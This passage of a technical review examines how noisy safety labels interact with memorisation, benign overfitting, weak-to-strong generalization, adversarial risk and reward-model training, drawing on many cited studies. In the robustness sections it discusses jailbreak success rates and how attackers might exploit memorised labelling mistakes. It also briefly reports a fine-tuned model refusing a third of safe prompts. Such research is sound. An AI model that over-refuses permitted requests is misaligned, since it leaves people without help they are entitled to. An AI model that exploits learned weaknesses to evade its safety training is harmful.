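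Separation also depends on the model. For the safety behaviour, the distance was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. On both behaviours, the 3B model was the least robust to flipped labels and the instruction-tuned model was the most robust. Separation beyond a certain distance brought little further benefit.

However, the geometry is far from what the theorem assumes. Llama's embeddings have a length of about 140, so if the distances use the same scale, the two cluster centres are only about 2° apart for the safety behaviour and 8° for the other. The prediction may still hold because the two clusters share a large component, which cancels when training compares them.

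Two behaviours are too few to show that separation caused the difference in robustness. The experiments also compare models trained at different noise rates, not checkpoints from the same run, so they cannot show whether fitting the flipped labels did harm.

### Learning from a supervisor that makes mistakes

A labeller who misunderstands a rule makes errors that depend on the prompt, unlike the random label flips in most of these results. The theory closest to this case treats the labeller as a weak model whose predictions become the training labels for a stronger one. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the stronger model, or student, outperforms its supervisor.

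Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this setup in 2023 as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) recounts that GPT-4 recovered most of the performance on standard language tasks that it would have had with human labels, but struggled with chess puzzles and reward modelling. Sometimes it learned to imitate the weaker model's mistakes.

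Wu and Sahai prove that a student can fit every label from a poor supervisor and still learn the correct rule. Their supervisor trains on a small set of correct labels and then labels a much larger set. Both models are linear and have Gaussian features, and the correct label depends on a single direction, which stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. As the problem grows, the supervisor's labels become almost as bad as random guesses. The student's error still approaches zero if it trains on enough of these labels, but with too few, its predictions are no better than random.

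In a simplified example, the supervisor's rule gives the correct direction a weight of 0.1 and a mixture of irrelevant directions a weight of 0.995, so the supervisor is wrong 47% of the time. If the irrelevant directions are weak in the student's features, the student might keep all of the first weight but only 1% of the second, and it would be wrong 3% of the time. The student could represent the faulty rule exactly, so the supervisor's mistakes are not independent noise. The student does not learn that rule because, with limited data, it can fit the labels more easily using its strongest features.

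This protection depends on having fewer weak labels than features, which the proof also requires so that the student can fit every label exactly. With far more labels than features, a least-squares fit would recover the supervisor's rule, including its mistakes.

### Which errors the student copies

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a more general account of which errors carry over. They divide each model's features into principal ones, which the data are sufficient to estimate reliably, and many weaker ones. The cost of learning from the supervisor is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and those it would have made after training on correct labels. For n examples with correct labels y, this gap is approximately

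‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖² / n

P_w keeps the part of the labels that the supervisor can express through its principal features, so (I − P_w)y is the supervisor's error. P_s keeps the part of that error that the student can express through its own principal features, and the student repeats this part on new inputs. The student can fit the rest of the error in its weaker features, where it has almost no effect on other predictions.

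Xue and colleagues use this formula to derive three conditions for benign overfitting. The weaker features must be uniform enough to fit arbitrary labels, the student must be able to predict almost perfectly after training on correct labels, and a substantial part of the supervisor's error must lie outside the student's principal features.

In the worked example, the correct label is a random number y with variance 1. The supervisor's input mixes y with an irrelevant quantity ζ, and y accounts for 60% of the input's variance. The supervisor's best prediction is 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with a mean squared error of 0.4. The student's features capture y clearly but omit ζ, so it memorises the ζ part of each training label and predicts only 0.6y on new inputs. Its mean squared error on those inputs is 0.4², or 0.16, even though it fits the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly.

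All of the remaining error comes from predictions that are too small. If only the sign mattered, as when deciding whether to refuse, the student would make no mistakes, while the supervisor would be wrong about 22% of the time.

If the student's principal features also included ζ, it would reproduce the supervisor's whole prediction and its error would stay at 0.4. This student would do as well as the first if both were trained on correct labels, but it does worse with weak labels because its features can represent the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

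The formula also suggests a way to predict results without correct labels, by comparing the two models' internal features. This measure correlated strongly with the student's error in three sets of experiments, including one in which 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B. It can't be applied directly to safety labels from people because it requires access to the supervisor's internal features.

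### Benign and harmful overfitting in one model

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds both outcomes in a student that learns its own features. Each input contains random noise plus an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The linear supervisor learns the easy signals but guesses at random when an input contains only a hard one. The student, a two-layer network, can learn both kinds.

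For refusals, an easy signal might be an explicit mention of a weapon, and a hard signal might be a code word for it. Labellers who don't know the code word would still mark a prompt for refusal if it also mentioned the weapon explicitly. A model could learn the code word from such prompts and then recognise requests that use only the code word, which the labellers would miss.

When data are scarce, the student always fits the supervisor's labels, and the outcome depends on

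n p² ‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d)

where n is the number of examples, p is the share with both signals, ‖ν‖ is the strength of the hard signal, σ is the noise level and d is the number of dimensions. Above one constant, overfitting is benign and the student learns the hard signals. Below another, it is harmful, and the student's error is at least 12% of the share of inputs that have only hard signals. Doubling the share with both signals helps as much as quadrupling the dataset.

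When data are abundant, the student performs best early in training. Oh and colleagues prove that it at first predicts the correct label for every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong, and makes almost no errors on new inputs. In their simulations, further training undid this. They have no proof for this later phase, but suggest that correctly labelled examples stop changing the weights once the student has fitted them, so the mislabelled hard examples dominate and the student begins to forget the hard signals.

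The simulations used a supervisor with 85.1% accuracy. A student with 75 examples fitted all its labels and stayed close to the supervisor's accuracy, while one with 2,000 ended up clearly more accurate. With 20,000 examples, the student became almost perfect and then got worse as it fitted more of the wrong labels.

A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave weaker evidence. After long training, the student was 1.4 percentage points worse than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and only 0.7 points better with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory. However, results at some sizes varied by several points between runs, and only the gain at 1,000 examples is clear.

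### When labellers' errors form a pattern

These results suggest that the harm from an error in safety labels depends partly on what the model can detect. Mistakes labellers make because they are tired may be unrelated to anything in the text, and would then be random to the model. If labellers instead follow a mistaken rule about medication, that rule would probably lie within what Xue and colleagues call the student's principal features, and the student would copy it.

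A more capable model may therefore copy errors that a weaker one could not. For example, if labellers are too lenient towards harmful requests in formal language, a model that represents formality could learn to comply with any harmful request that is phrased formally, while a model that doesn't would have to memorise the mistakes one by one.

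## Why fitting noise can weaken a model against hostile inputs

A labelling mistake that a model memorises as an isolated exception hardly affects its average accuracy, but an attacker can search for that exception. Suppose the earlier model, which memorised 100 wrong refusal labels and was right about almost everything else, answers 0.001% of new requests wrongly because of each mistake. Together, the mistakes add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate. But if, for each mistake, 0.5% of requests could be changed slightly to trigger it, then up to half of all requests are a slight change away from a wrong answer.

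Adversarial risk measures this exposure. It is the probability that a small change to a random input makes the model err. If f is the model, f* gives the correct answer and ρ is the largest change allowed, then

adversarial risk = P(some z within distance ρ of x has f(z) ≠ f*(x))

Setting ρ to zero gives the ordinary error rate, which is the only rate that proofs of benign overfitting control.

### A theorem about every interpolating classifier

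Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove that enough random label noise makes any interpolating classifier vulnerable, whatever its architecture or training method. They write η for the noise rate. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together contain every possible input. If the number of training examples m satisfies

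m ≥ (8N/η) log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4.

The proof starts with the inputs that share the more common correct answer, which make up at least half of all inputs. It covers them with N balls of radius ρ/2 and discards any ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of them. The discarded balls hold less than half of these inputs, so the remaining balls contain at least a quarter of all inputs. With m this large, each remaining ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training example, and the classifier reproduces its wrong label. Any two points in a ball are at most ρ apart, so every input in a remaining ball is within ρ of a point the classifier gets wrong.

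For N = 100, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8,000 × log 4,000, or about 66,000 examples. The proof relies on at least a quarter of these, about 16,600, having the more common answer. Even the sparsest ball it keeps should then contain about eight wrong labels, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 4,000. Across 100 balls, the chance that any lacks a wrong label is at most 2.5%. The remaining 2.5% of δ allows for an unlucky sample with too few examples of the common answer. The same guarantee holds with less noise but takes more examples, about 660,000 at a noise rate of 1%.

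### Why the theorem needs so many examples

Covering numbers grow exponentially with dimension. Covering a unit square takes 25 squares with sides of 0.2, covering a unit cube takes 125 cubes with the same sides, and covering a 784-dimensional unit cube takes 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, and allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.2 corresponds to cubes of this size. Paleka and Sanyal's rougher estimate is higher, at 10⁷⁸⁴ examples.

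The theorem doesn't explain the experimental results, even allowing for the fact that real images fill only a tiny part of that cube. On CIFAR-10, raising the label noise rate from 10% to 70% cut the change to an image needed for 80% adversarial error from about 0.004 to 0.001. Paleka and Sanyal calculate that the theorem could explain this only if the images varied in fewer than two dimensions.

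But nobody can prove a much better bound without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where almost all points are far apart. A classifier can memorise 1.01ᵈ noisy labels on these inputs, classify all the others correctly, and still have an adversarial risk close to zero. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of the final layer in a typical 8-billion-parameter model, that is about 5 × 10¹⁷ labels.

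The theorem requires far fewer examples when many inputs are nearly alike. In a more general version, if a share s of the inputs fits inside N balls, (8N/(sη)) log(2N/δ) examples guarantee an adversarial risk of at least s/4. If 20% of inputs fell into ten tight clusters, about 24,000 examples with 10% noise would guarantee a risk of at least 5%. Safety datasets can be that large, so the theorem is most relevant to their near-duplicate prompts.

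### How benign overfitting creates large weights

The classifier on the sphere stores each error at a single point. Actual training methods are less tidy, as Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show for the minimum-norm linear regression that Bartlett and colleagues studied. Moving an input by a distance α can change the prediction by as much as α‖θ̂‖, where θ̂ is the vector of learned weights. Storing noise in weak directions requires large weights. Up to a constant factor, ‖θ̂‖² is at least

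nσ² / (total variance of the weak directions)

The earlier case had 1,000 examples, with ten strong directions of variance 1 and a million weak ones of variance 0.00001. The weak variances add up to 10, so fitting the noise makes ‖θ̂‖² about 100σ². The errors stored in the weak directions change the prediction for a random new input by only about 0.03σ. But shifting the input by 0.1 in the direction of θ̂, about 2% of a typical input's length, changes the prediction by about σ, as much as a typical label error.

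As the dataset grows in this setting, the ordinary error approaches zero while the adversarial error increases without limit, unless the noise is very small. Without noise, the learned weight vector is never longer than the true one, so the vulnerability comes from fitting the noise. Penalising large weights helps, but under further conditions no penalty can both keep the adversarial error bounded and preserve the fast decline in ordinary error. Hao and Zhang prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks that stay close to their starting weights.

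Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, show that any method that fits noisy labels exactly is less robust than the best method that doesn't. Leaving a large enough error on each training example avoids this loss of robustness. They also find that more data can make a method that fits its labels exactly less robust, because an attacker altering an input can then reach more training examples with noisy labels and choose the one that causes the largest error.

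Fitting the training data is not harmful in itself. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified image model can fit its data almost perfectly and still resist small changes to its input images. But every label in the paper's data is correct, so the model has no wrong answers to memorise.

### Early experiments with networks

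Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one of a 1. They flipped some labels and trained a network to fit them all. With strong pixel noise, test error stayed near zero over a range of label noise rates while adversarial error jumped. With weak pixel noise, images of the same digit were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low.

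The researchers also compared checkpoints from one training run. By step 20, the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones. By step 160, it had fitted the wrong labels too, and far more small changes to an image could fool it. Most of the altered images that fooled it were close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal features. This is fairly direct evidence that fitting the wrong labels caused the weakness, though the task was very simple.

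On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error again rose much faster than test error as the share of random labels grew. In another test, the team randomised 15% of the labels, and ordinary training fitted all of them. Robust training, which requires a network to give the same answer for an image and every slightly altered version of it, left 997 training images misclassified, 994 of which had randomised labels. The robust network still fitted most of the wrong labels, however, since about 8,100 of MNIST's 60,000 training labels would have been wrong. Robust training also tended to fail to learn rare but correctly labelled images, much as early stopping can fail to learn a rare but correct refusal.

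Networks trained on clean labels were also vulnerable, so noise was not the only cause. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the shape of the regions a network misclassifies also contributes. In their example, all the data lie on a line in a plane. A classifier fits each wrong label at one point on the line, but also gives the wrong answer across a wide area just above it. Ordinary test inputs lie on the line, so test error stays near zero, but a slight upward shift moves many inputs into a misclassified area. They conjecture that networks with one hidden layer have a similar weakness, which would appear with far fewer examples than their theorem requires.

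### Human errors compared with random flips

Random label flips are close to the worst case. Paleka and Sanyal prove that they produce at least half the adversarial risk an attacker could achieve by choosing which examples to mislabel, if changes to the inputs can be twice as large and the dataset is larger by a logarithmic factor.

In their experiments, fitting random label flips made image classifiers more vulnerable to hostile inputs than fitting human errors at the same rate did. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, until they fit every training label. The labels were chosen by a majority of three people, and about 9% were wrong in CIFAR-10 and 40% in CIFAR-100. The result held on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the classifier trained on human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

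A likely reason is that people tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours. Suppose half of all requests to a model belong to 10 common types and half to 10,000 rare ones, and a wrong label exposes every request of its type. If 100 errors fall at random among 1,000 training examples, about five land in each common type, exposing roughly half of all requests. If all 100 fall on rare types, they expose at most 0.5% of requests.

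Errors in safety labels may be more common on adversarial prompts, which often disguise their purpose. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rechecked labels in WildGuardMix, a dataset of safe and harmful prompts. They changed labels from safe to harmful in 18.7% of adversarial cases but only 7.0% of ordinary ones. The paper attributes the difference to automated labellers missing the disguised intent, so these figures don't measure human error. But a model that memorised such labels would make more mistakes on the kinds of prompt that attackers write.

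### From small changes to new wordings

People who attack a language model usually reword a prompt rather than add small numbers to a vector. The distance between two prompts is a poor guide to whether their intent differs, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful, while a complete rewrite can leave its purpose intact. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) offers a more suitable definition, describing a successful hostile prompt as a failure of invariance in which the harmful intent stays the same but the new wording stops the model from refusing.

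The theorem's proof still works with this definition because it only requires N groups of inputs where an attacker can swap any input for any other in the same group. N can therefore be the number of distinct intents. With 10% random noise, 100 intents would again require about 66,000 labels, and 10,000 intents about 10 million.

But the result then means much less. It guarantees only that some wording gets a wrong answer, and that wording might be the exact training prompt that someone mislabelled. An attacker would have to guess it. The error must also run in the right direction. A model that memorised a refusal of "How do I kill a frozen process?" is no easier to misuse, so only harmful prompts marked for compliance help an attacker. The danger is greatest if such a mistake spreads to similar wordings but not far enough to show up in ordinary tests. (Wrong answers can also spread to unrelated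 prompts, a separate problem covered later.)

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measures how much wording affects the verdicts of guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. Its main measure is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase flips the model's verdict. This is close to adversarial risk, with paraphrases in place of small perturbations, but it compares the verdict on each paraphrase with the model's original verdict, which may be wrong. It also does not show whether noise in the training labels caused the flips.

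### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how often hostile prompts succeed at different noise rates in safety labels, so the link is a conjecture for language models.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, come closest to testing whether fitting wrong labels weakens a model against hostile inputs. They flipped up to 40% of the preference labels in a PKU-SafeRLHF training set, but they report only a win rate on clean validation data for those models. They ran their tests on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with models trained without added flips. LLaMA-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 41% of these requests after DPO. Two variants designed for noisy labels, rDPO and Dr.DPO, reduced this to 6% and 2%, but another, cDPO, raised it to 61%. The variants also differ in how strongly they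 increase the reward margin, so these results can't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

A model's resistance to attacks can change a lot even when the training labels stay the same. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, all the models trained on the same cleaned preference pairs. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard and updating the reference model between stages cut the success rate of five attacks by an average of 16.5 percentage points. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that models with only SFT were usually 10% to 40% more robust than counterparts with an added DPO stage, but this comparison does not separate label noise from the other effects of DPO.

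Pretraining also affects which hostile prompts a model fails to refuse. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and compared how often each failed to refuse each hostile prompt. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two copies of one pretrained model, but only 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data. Errors in the shared safety labels can't explain that drop, although they might explain some of the remaining correlation.

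A direct test would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on data with different shares of the safety labels flipped, and save checkpoints before and after each copy fits the flipped labels. If memorising wrong labels causes the weakness, hostile prompts should succeed more often at the later checkpoints, especially when they resemble harmful training prompts that were mislabelled as safe to answer.

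## Whether fine-tuned models fit their noisy labels

Developers usually stop training reward models before the models have fitted all their labels. A few more passes over the data are enough to fit most of the labels, and even a small adapter has the capacity to fit all of them.

### How many passes developers make

The InstructGPT and Llama 2 teams (Llama 2 is a chat model that Meta released in 2023) trained their reward models for the usual single pass over the data, and both found that longer training led to overfitting. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted even within one pass when the team shuffled all its comparisons together. A labeller who ranked nine responses to a prompt produced 36 pairs, and each response appeared in eight of them, so the model trained on the same text repeatedly. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step.

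Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often runs for longer than preference training, as with InstructGPT's 16 passes over the SFT data, so a model is probably more likely to fit wrong refusal labels than wrong preference labels.

Developers rarely publish the share of training labels that a finished reward model reproduces. The accuracy they log during a single training pass effectively measures accuracy on new pairs instead, because the model ranks each pair before training on it.

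A model seldom fits every training label after one pass over the data. When it first sees a wrong label, it has learned only from other examples, most of which favour the correct answer. If it favours the correct answer by a margin of 2 on similar pairs, its margin for the wrong label starts at −2. A single update would have to raise that margin by more than 2 to fit the label, and later examples with correct labels would push it back down. At normal learning rates, the model has to see the wrong label repeatedly to fit it.

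Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how many passes small transformers needed to fit 99% of a set of random labels. The number depended on f, the share of the model's storage capacity that the labels would fill:

passes ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

This gives about 15 passes for labels that fill 2% of the capacity and about 3,100 for labels that fill half of it. These models started from random weights, and each label was one of many possible numbers. A pretrained model might therefore need fewer passes to memorise a choice between two responses.

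Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used SFT to train a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on questions about personnel records. They planted random eight-digit numbers in the data, which the model could learn only by memorising them. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in a number that appeared once, which raises the model's typical probability for each correct digit from 10% to only about 15%. The probability was about 52% for numbers that appeared four times and about 80% for those that appeared 16 times.

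Copies in the data therefore work much like extra passes. A model may not fit a one-off labelling mistake in a short training run, but if a labeller makes the same mistake on 16 nearly identical prompts, the model has 16 chances to learn it in a single pass.

### What DPO changes before validation loss rises

A DPO model can fit a preference label and still be more likely to write the rejected response. The reward margin is positive if training has raised the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, even if the starting model favoured the rejected response so strongly that it is still more likely.

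Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied the stricter condition. Their ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. If the starting model favours the rejected response by c nats, DPO reverses the order only once the loss on that pair has fallen to

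−log σ(βc)

With β = 0.1 and a starting model that is 1,000 times more likely to write the rejected response, c (the natural log of that ratio) is about 6.9, and the loss must fall to 0.41 before the model favors the chosen response. If c is 30, the loss must fall to 0.05. The label counts as fitted once the loss is below 0.693.

Chen and colleagues trained three language models on HH-RLHF and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In a five-pass run with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. Until then, training mostly widened the margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy did not improve much until long after validation loss had begun to rise.

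In principle, DPO could do far more than it does in real training. If 80% of people prefer the chosen response and the model learns that percentage exactly, then with β = 0.1 its odds of producing the chosen response over the other one rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. That would reverse any pair in which the starting model favoured the other response by less than a million to one.

If a labeller mistakenly prefers a harmful reply to a refusal, a starting model that favours the refusal will probably still favour it after a short DPO run. But the same run will also leave many of the starting model's mistakes in place, even where the label is correct.

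DPO may still have fitted wrong labels in the experiment, if fitting a label means reaching a positive reward margin, because margins also grew on pairs that the model kept ranking in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy is also hard to interpret because longer responses tend to have a lower total probability. Four released chat models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly on one validation set, but 53% or 54% after adjusting for length.

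Chen and colleagues also tracked the win rate, the share of a model's responses that a GPT-4-based judge preferred to a baseline. During one pass of DPO, the win rate first rose with ranking accuracy, then fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Validation loss was still falling at that point, so a developer who stops DPO at the lowest validation loss may train for too long. The experiment didn't vary label noise, so it doesn't show whether wrong labels caused the drop in win rate.

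### Which labels a reward model memorises

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, deliberately kept training reward models past the point where they performed best. They used preference pairs from two collections of chatbot conversations. PRISM, the source of the contradictory ratings described earlier, supplied 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, with responses from 21 models. The English part of Community Alignment supplied 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, with all responses from one model. Neither is a safety dataset, though some PRISM conversations cover controversial subjects.

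Between the first and third passes through the training data, validation accuracy fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Because the checkpoints come from the same runs on fixed, noisy data, these drops are direct evidence that the extra fitting did some harm. If a quarter of the validation labels were wrong at random, the losses measured against correct labels would be about twice as large. Some of the harm may have come from other kinds of overfitting, such as linking a correct label to an irrelevant detail, and this comparison can't separate that from the effect of wrong labels.

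To see which pairs the models had memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues used a measure called counterfactual memorisation, which builds on Feldman's work:

average P(chosen beats rejected) when the pair is in the training data − average P(chosen beats rejected) when it is not

They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of each dataset. For each person, 20 models trained on that person's pairs and the other five did not. If the 20 models give a pair's chosen response a 95% chance of winning on average and the other five give it 40%, the pair's score is the difference, 0.55. If the other five give it 93%, the score is 0.02, because the models predict that label almost as well without training on it.

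Once a model has fitted a wrong label, that label should have a high score, because the other examples support the opposite label. A correct label on an unusual pair should also have a high score, as with the one-off refusals to which Feldman's argument applies. A high score therefore identifies an exception but can't show whether its label is a mistake.

After three passes, the models had fitted most pairs, but they also predicted most of those pairs well without training on them. High memorisation scores were rare. Five of the PRISM runs continued to ten passes, and their training loss kept dropping sharply at the start of each new pass. Verhoeven and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had memorised all the data. Models may therefore need only several passes to fit all their training labels, even though validation results are best after one.

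The researchers then looked for what the memorised pairs had in common. They described each response with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets recorded about users and models. A small neural network predicted the memorisation scores from the differences between the two responses. It explained only 39% of the variation in the scores in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

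One of the strongest predictors was how much people preferred the chosen response. Training on a pair helped most when the preference was strong, but a strong preference helped much less on pairs the models had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation, because they think a good reward model would use general rules to recognise obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones.

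Part of this pattern may come from the experimental setup. On PRISM, the training loss included each person's strength of preference, which could have made the models treat those pairs differently. On Community Alignment, the researchers estimated strength of preference from prompts that several people had answered. A weak preference there can mean that people chose different responses to the same prompt, in which case no model can fit all of their labels.

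If the pattern is real, it is fairly reassuring about label noise, because labellers probably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and the models fit those labels least. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest new training objectives that encourage models to memorise the labels for these close pairs. If the labels are noisy, this could easily make a model memorise more of the errors.

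The models also memorised labels that reflected how each dataset was collected. In PRISM, they learned to favour the style of certain chatbots, then had to memorise the pairs in which a person preferred a less popular one. In Community Alignment, they memorised many labels from people with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these users and the others in their English or choice of topics, but almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment. Their labels weren't necessarily wrong, since they followed a pattern that the models couldn't learn from the other users' labels.

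### When refusals become the exceptions

The models readily predicted people's preference for a response that complied with the request, but did much worse when people preferred a refusal. In PRISM, disclaimers and similar signs of reluctance were associated with high memorisation scores. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models generalise naturally to compliance but must memorise refusals.

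The models also had to memorise pairs in which a brief answer won, because they predicted that people would prefer longer and more complex responses. In some of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the chosen response was a single word. The models had moderate accuracy on pairs about divisive political topics, whether or not they had trained on those pairs.

In safety training, a correct preference for a refusal can look like noise. Suppose most prompts in a dataset are harmless and labellers usually prefer the helpful answer. A reward model trained for only one pass over the data will have learned to reward helpfulness, but it may not yet have learned the few pairs in which a refusal was right.

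But models can also overgeneralise refusal. After DPO on the full HH-RLHF dataset, the GPT-2 model that Chehbouni and colleagues trained refused a third of safe prompts. Which behaviour a model has to memorise as an exception seems to depend on which behaviour most of its labels favour.

The evidence on refusals comes mainly from PRISM, because the two responses in a Community Alignment pair rarely differed in whether they refused. A language model, GPT-4.1-nano, classified each response as complying or refusing. The analysis is correlational, so it can't prove that a refusal caused a model to memorise a pair. The individual scores are also noisy, because only five models were trained without each pair.

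Verhoeven and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model with a LoRA adapter for the main experiment. In a smaller set of runs, a 3-billion-parameter model memorised slightly more, and its scores correlated strongly with those of the 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers also expect the findings to hold for full fine-tuning, although earlier studies found that adapters memorise less than full fine-tuning does at the same level of performance.

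### Learning the right sum, then the wrong one

Arithmetic makes it easier to see what happens when a model fits a wrong label, because every question has a known answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. For example, the training data might give 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473, instead of 5485.

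After about 200 passes, the main model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after about 250 passes. By the end of training, at about 600 passes, it reproduced almost all the wrong answers and still got nearly every new sum right. The hypothetical model that stored its 100 wrong refusal labels as exceptions behaves the same way.

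The network still computed the correct answers to mislabelled sums after it had memorised the wrong labels. Du and colleagues applied its output layer to its internal state partway through the calculation. At the third of four layers, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. By the last layer, the wrong digit had almost always replaced the correct one.

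They also copied neuron activations from an early checkpoint into the finished model. This removed much of its memory of the wrong answers without reducing its accuracy on new sums. The neurons they examined kept their general pattern of activity, with small changes for particular mislabelled sums. One neuron that normally responded strongly to totals between 7,000 and 9,000 became almost silent for 3536 + 4028, which allowed the model to give the memorised answer of 6108 instead of 7564.

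A second task required two steps of reasoning, such as identifying Adam's mentor and then the mentor's crush. When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the network's internal state, the model also became worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised. Recalling those answers therefore depended partly on the same reasoning that leads to the correct ones, although the model could have memorised them without working out who the mentor was.

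Addition favours harmless memorisation because one exact rule covers every sum and 95% of the training answers follow it. The researchers also chose the wrong answers at random and made every digit differ from the correct one, so no simple mistake could explain them. If the wrong answers had all come from forgetting to carry, the model could have learned that as a second rule and applied it to new sums.

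Safety labels have no such exact rule, and their errors often have a pattern. Estimates of the noise rate in HH-RLHF also start at about 25%, while Du and colleagues tested only 2%, 5% and 10%. They expect generalization to break down eventually as noise increases.

Models sometimes memorise their training answers before they learn the rule. In Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, larger models often did this because increasing model size speeds up memorisation more than rule-learning. The smaller successful models learned the rule without memorising the answers first. Safety fine-tuning may not follow the same pattern, because the answers in these experiments were all correct and a pretrained language model may already have learned most of the rule it needs.

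### How many labels fit in an adapter

A preference label chooses between two responses, so it contains at most one bit of information. The labels for the roughly 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF therefore contain at most about 20 kilobytes. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that already predicts every correct label still has to store about 0.81 bits per label, or about 16 kilobytes in total, to reproduce the dataset's labels.

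Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many bits each model stored. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, since with a better training method, the models might store more.

LoRA adapters hold somewhat less per parameter. On a small model, Tan and colleagues measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on the adapter. The smallest adapters on Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* similarly compares the information in training data with the size of an adapter. It reports that the smallest standard adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with rank 1, has 3 million parameters.

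The table compares these capacities with the 161,000 labels, assuming 2 bits per parameter for adapters and for a linear score, and 3.6 bits for full fine-tuning.

| What developers train | Parameters | Approximate capacity | Share that 161,000 labels would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score on the final layer of an 8B model | 4,096 | 8,200 bits | About 20 times too many labels |
| Rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B | 3 million | 6 million bits | 2.7% |
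| Adapter used by Verhoeven and colleagues | 22.5 million | 45 million bits | 0.4% |
| All weights of an 8B model | 8 billion | 29 billion bits | 0.0006% |

Only the linear score lacks the capacity to fit every training label exactly. An earlier proof showed that low-rank adapters can't produce every possible assignment of labels, but they have so much spare capacity that this limit is unlikely to matter for most preference datasets.

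The estimates are rough because storing random text is a different task from attaching a label to a prompt. Song and Ye measured something closer to the labeling task and found a capacity of about 0.79 bits per parameter for random labels. Even at that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold about 15 times as many bits as the labels contain.

How much an adapter stores per parameter also depends on which layers it is attached to. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, stored 0.53 bits per parameter, while one on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 2.27.

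Reproducing example responses word for word takes much more capacity than fitting the decisions to refuse or comply. If 42,000 responses averaged 100 tokens and each token contained one bit that the model couldn't predict, they would hold 4.2 million bits, most of the rank-1 adapter's capacity. An adapter could therefore fit every decision long before it could reproduce every response.

A model with enough capacity to memorise its labels won't necessarily do so quickly. Tan and colleagues reached their capacity figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B after about 320 passes over 3,200 random sequences. A reward model trained for one pass over HH-RLHF leaves most of the labels unmemorised because it has had too little training, not because it has too few parameters.

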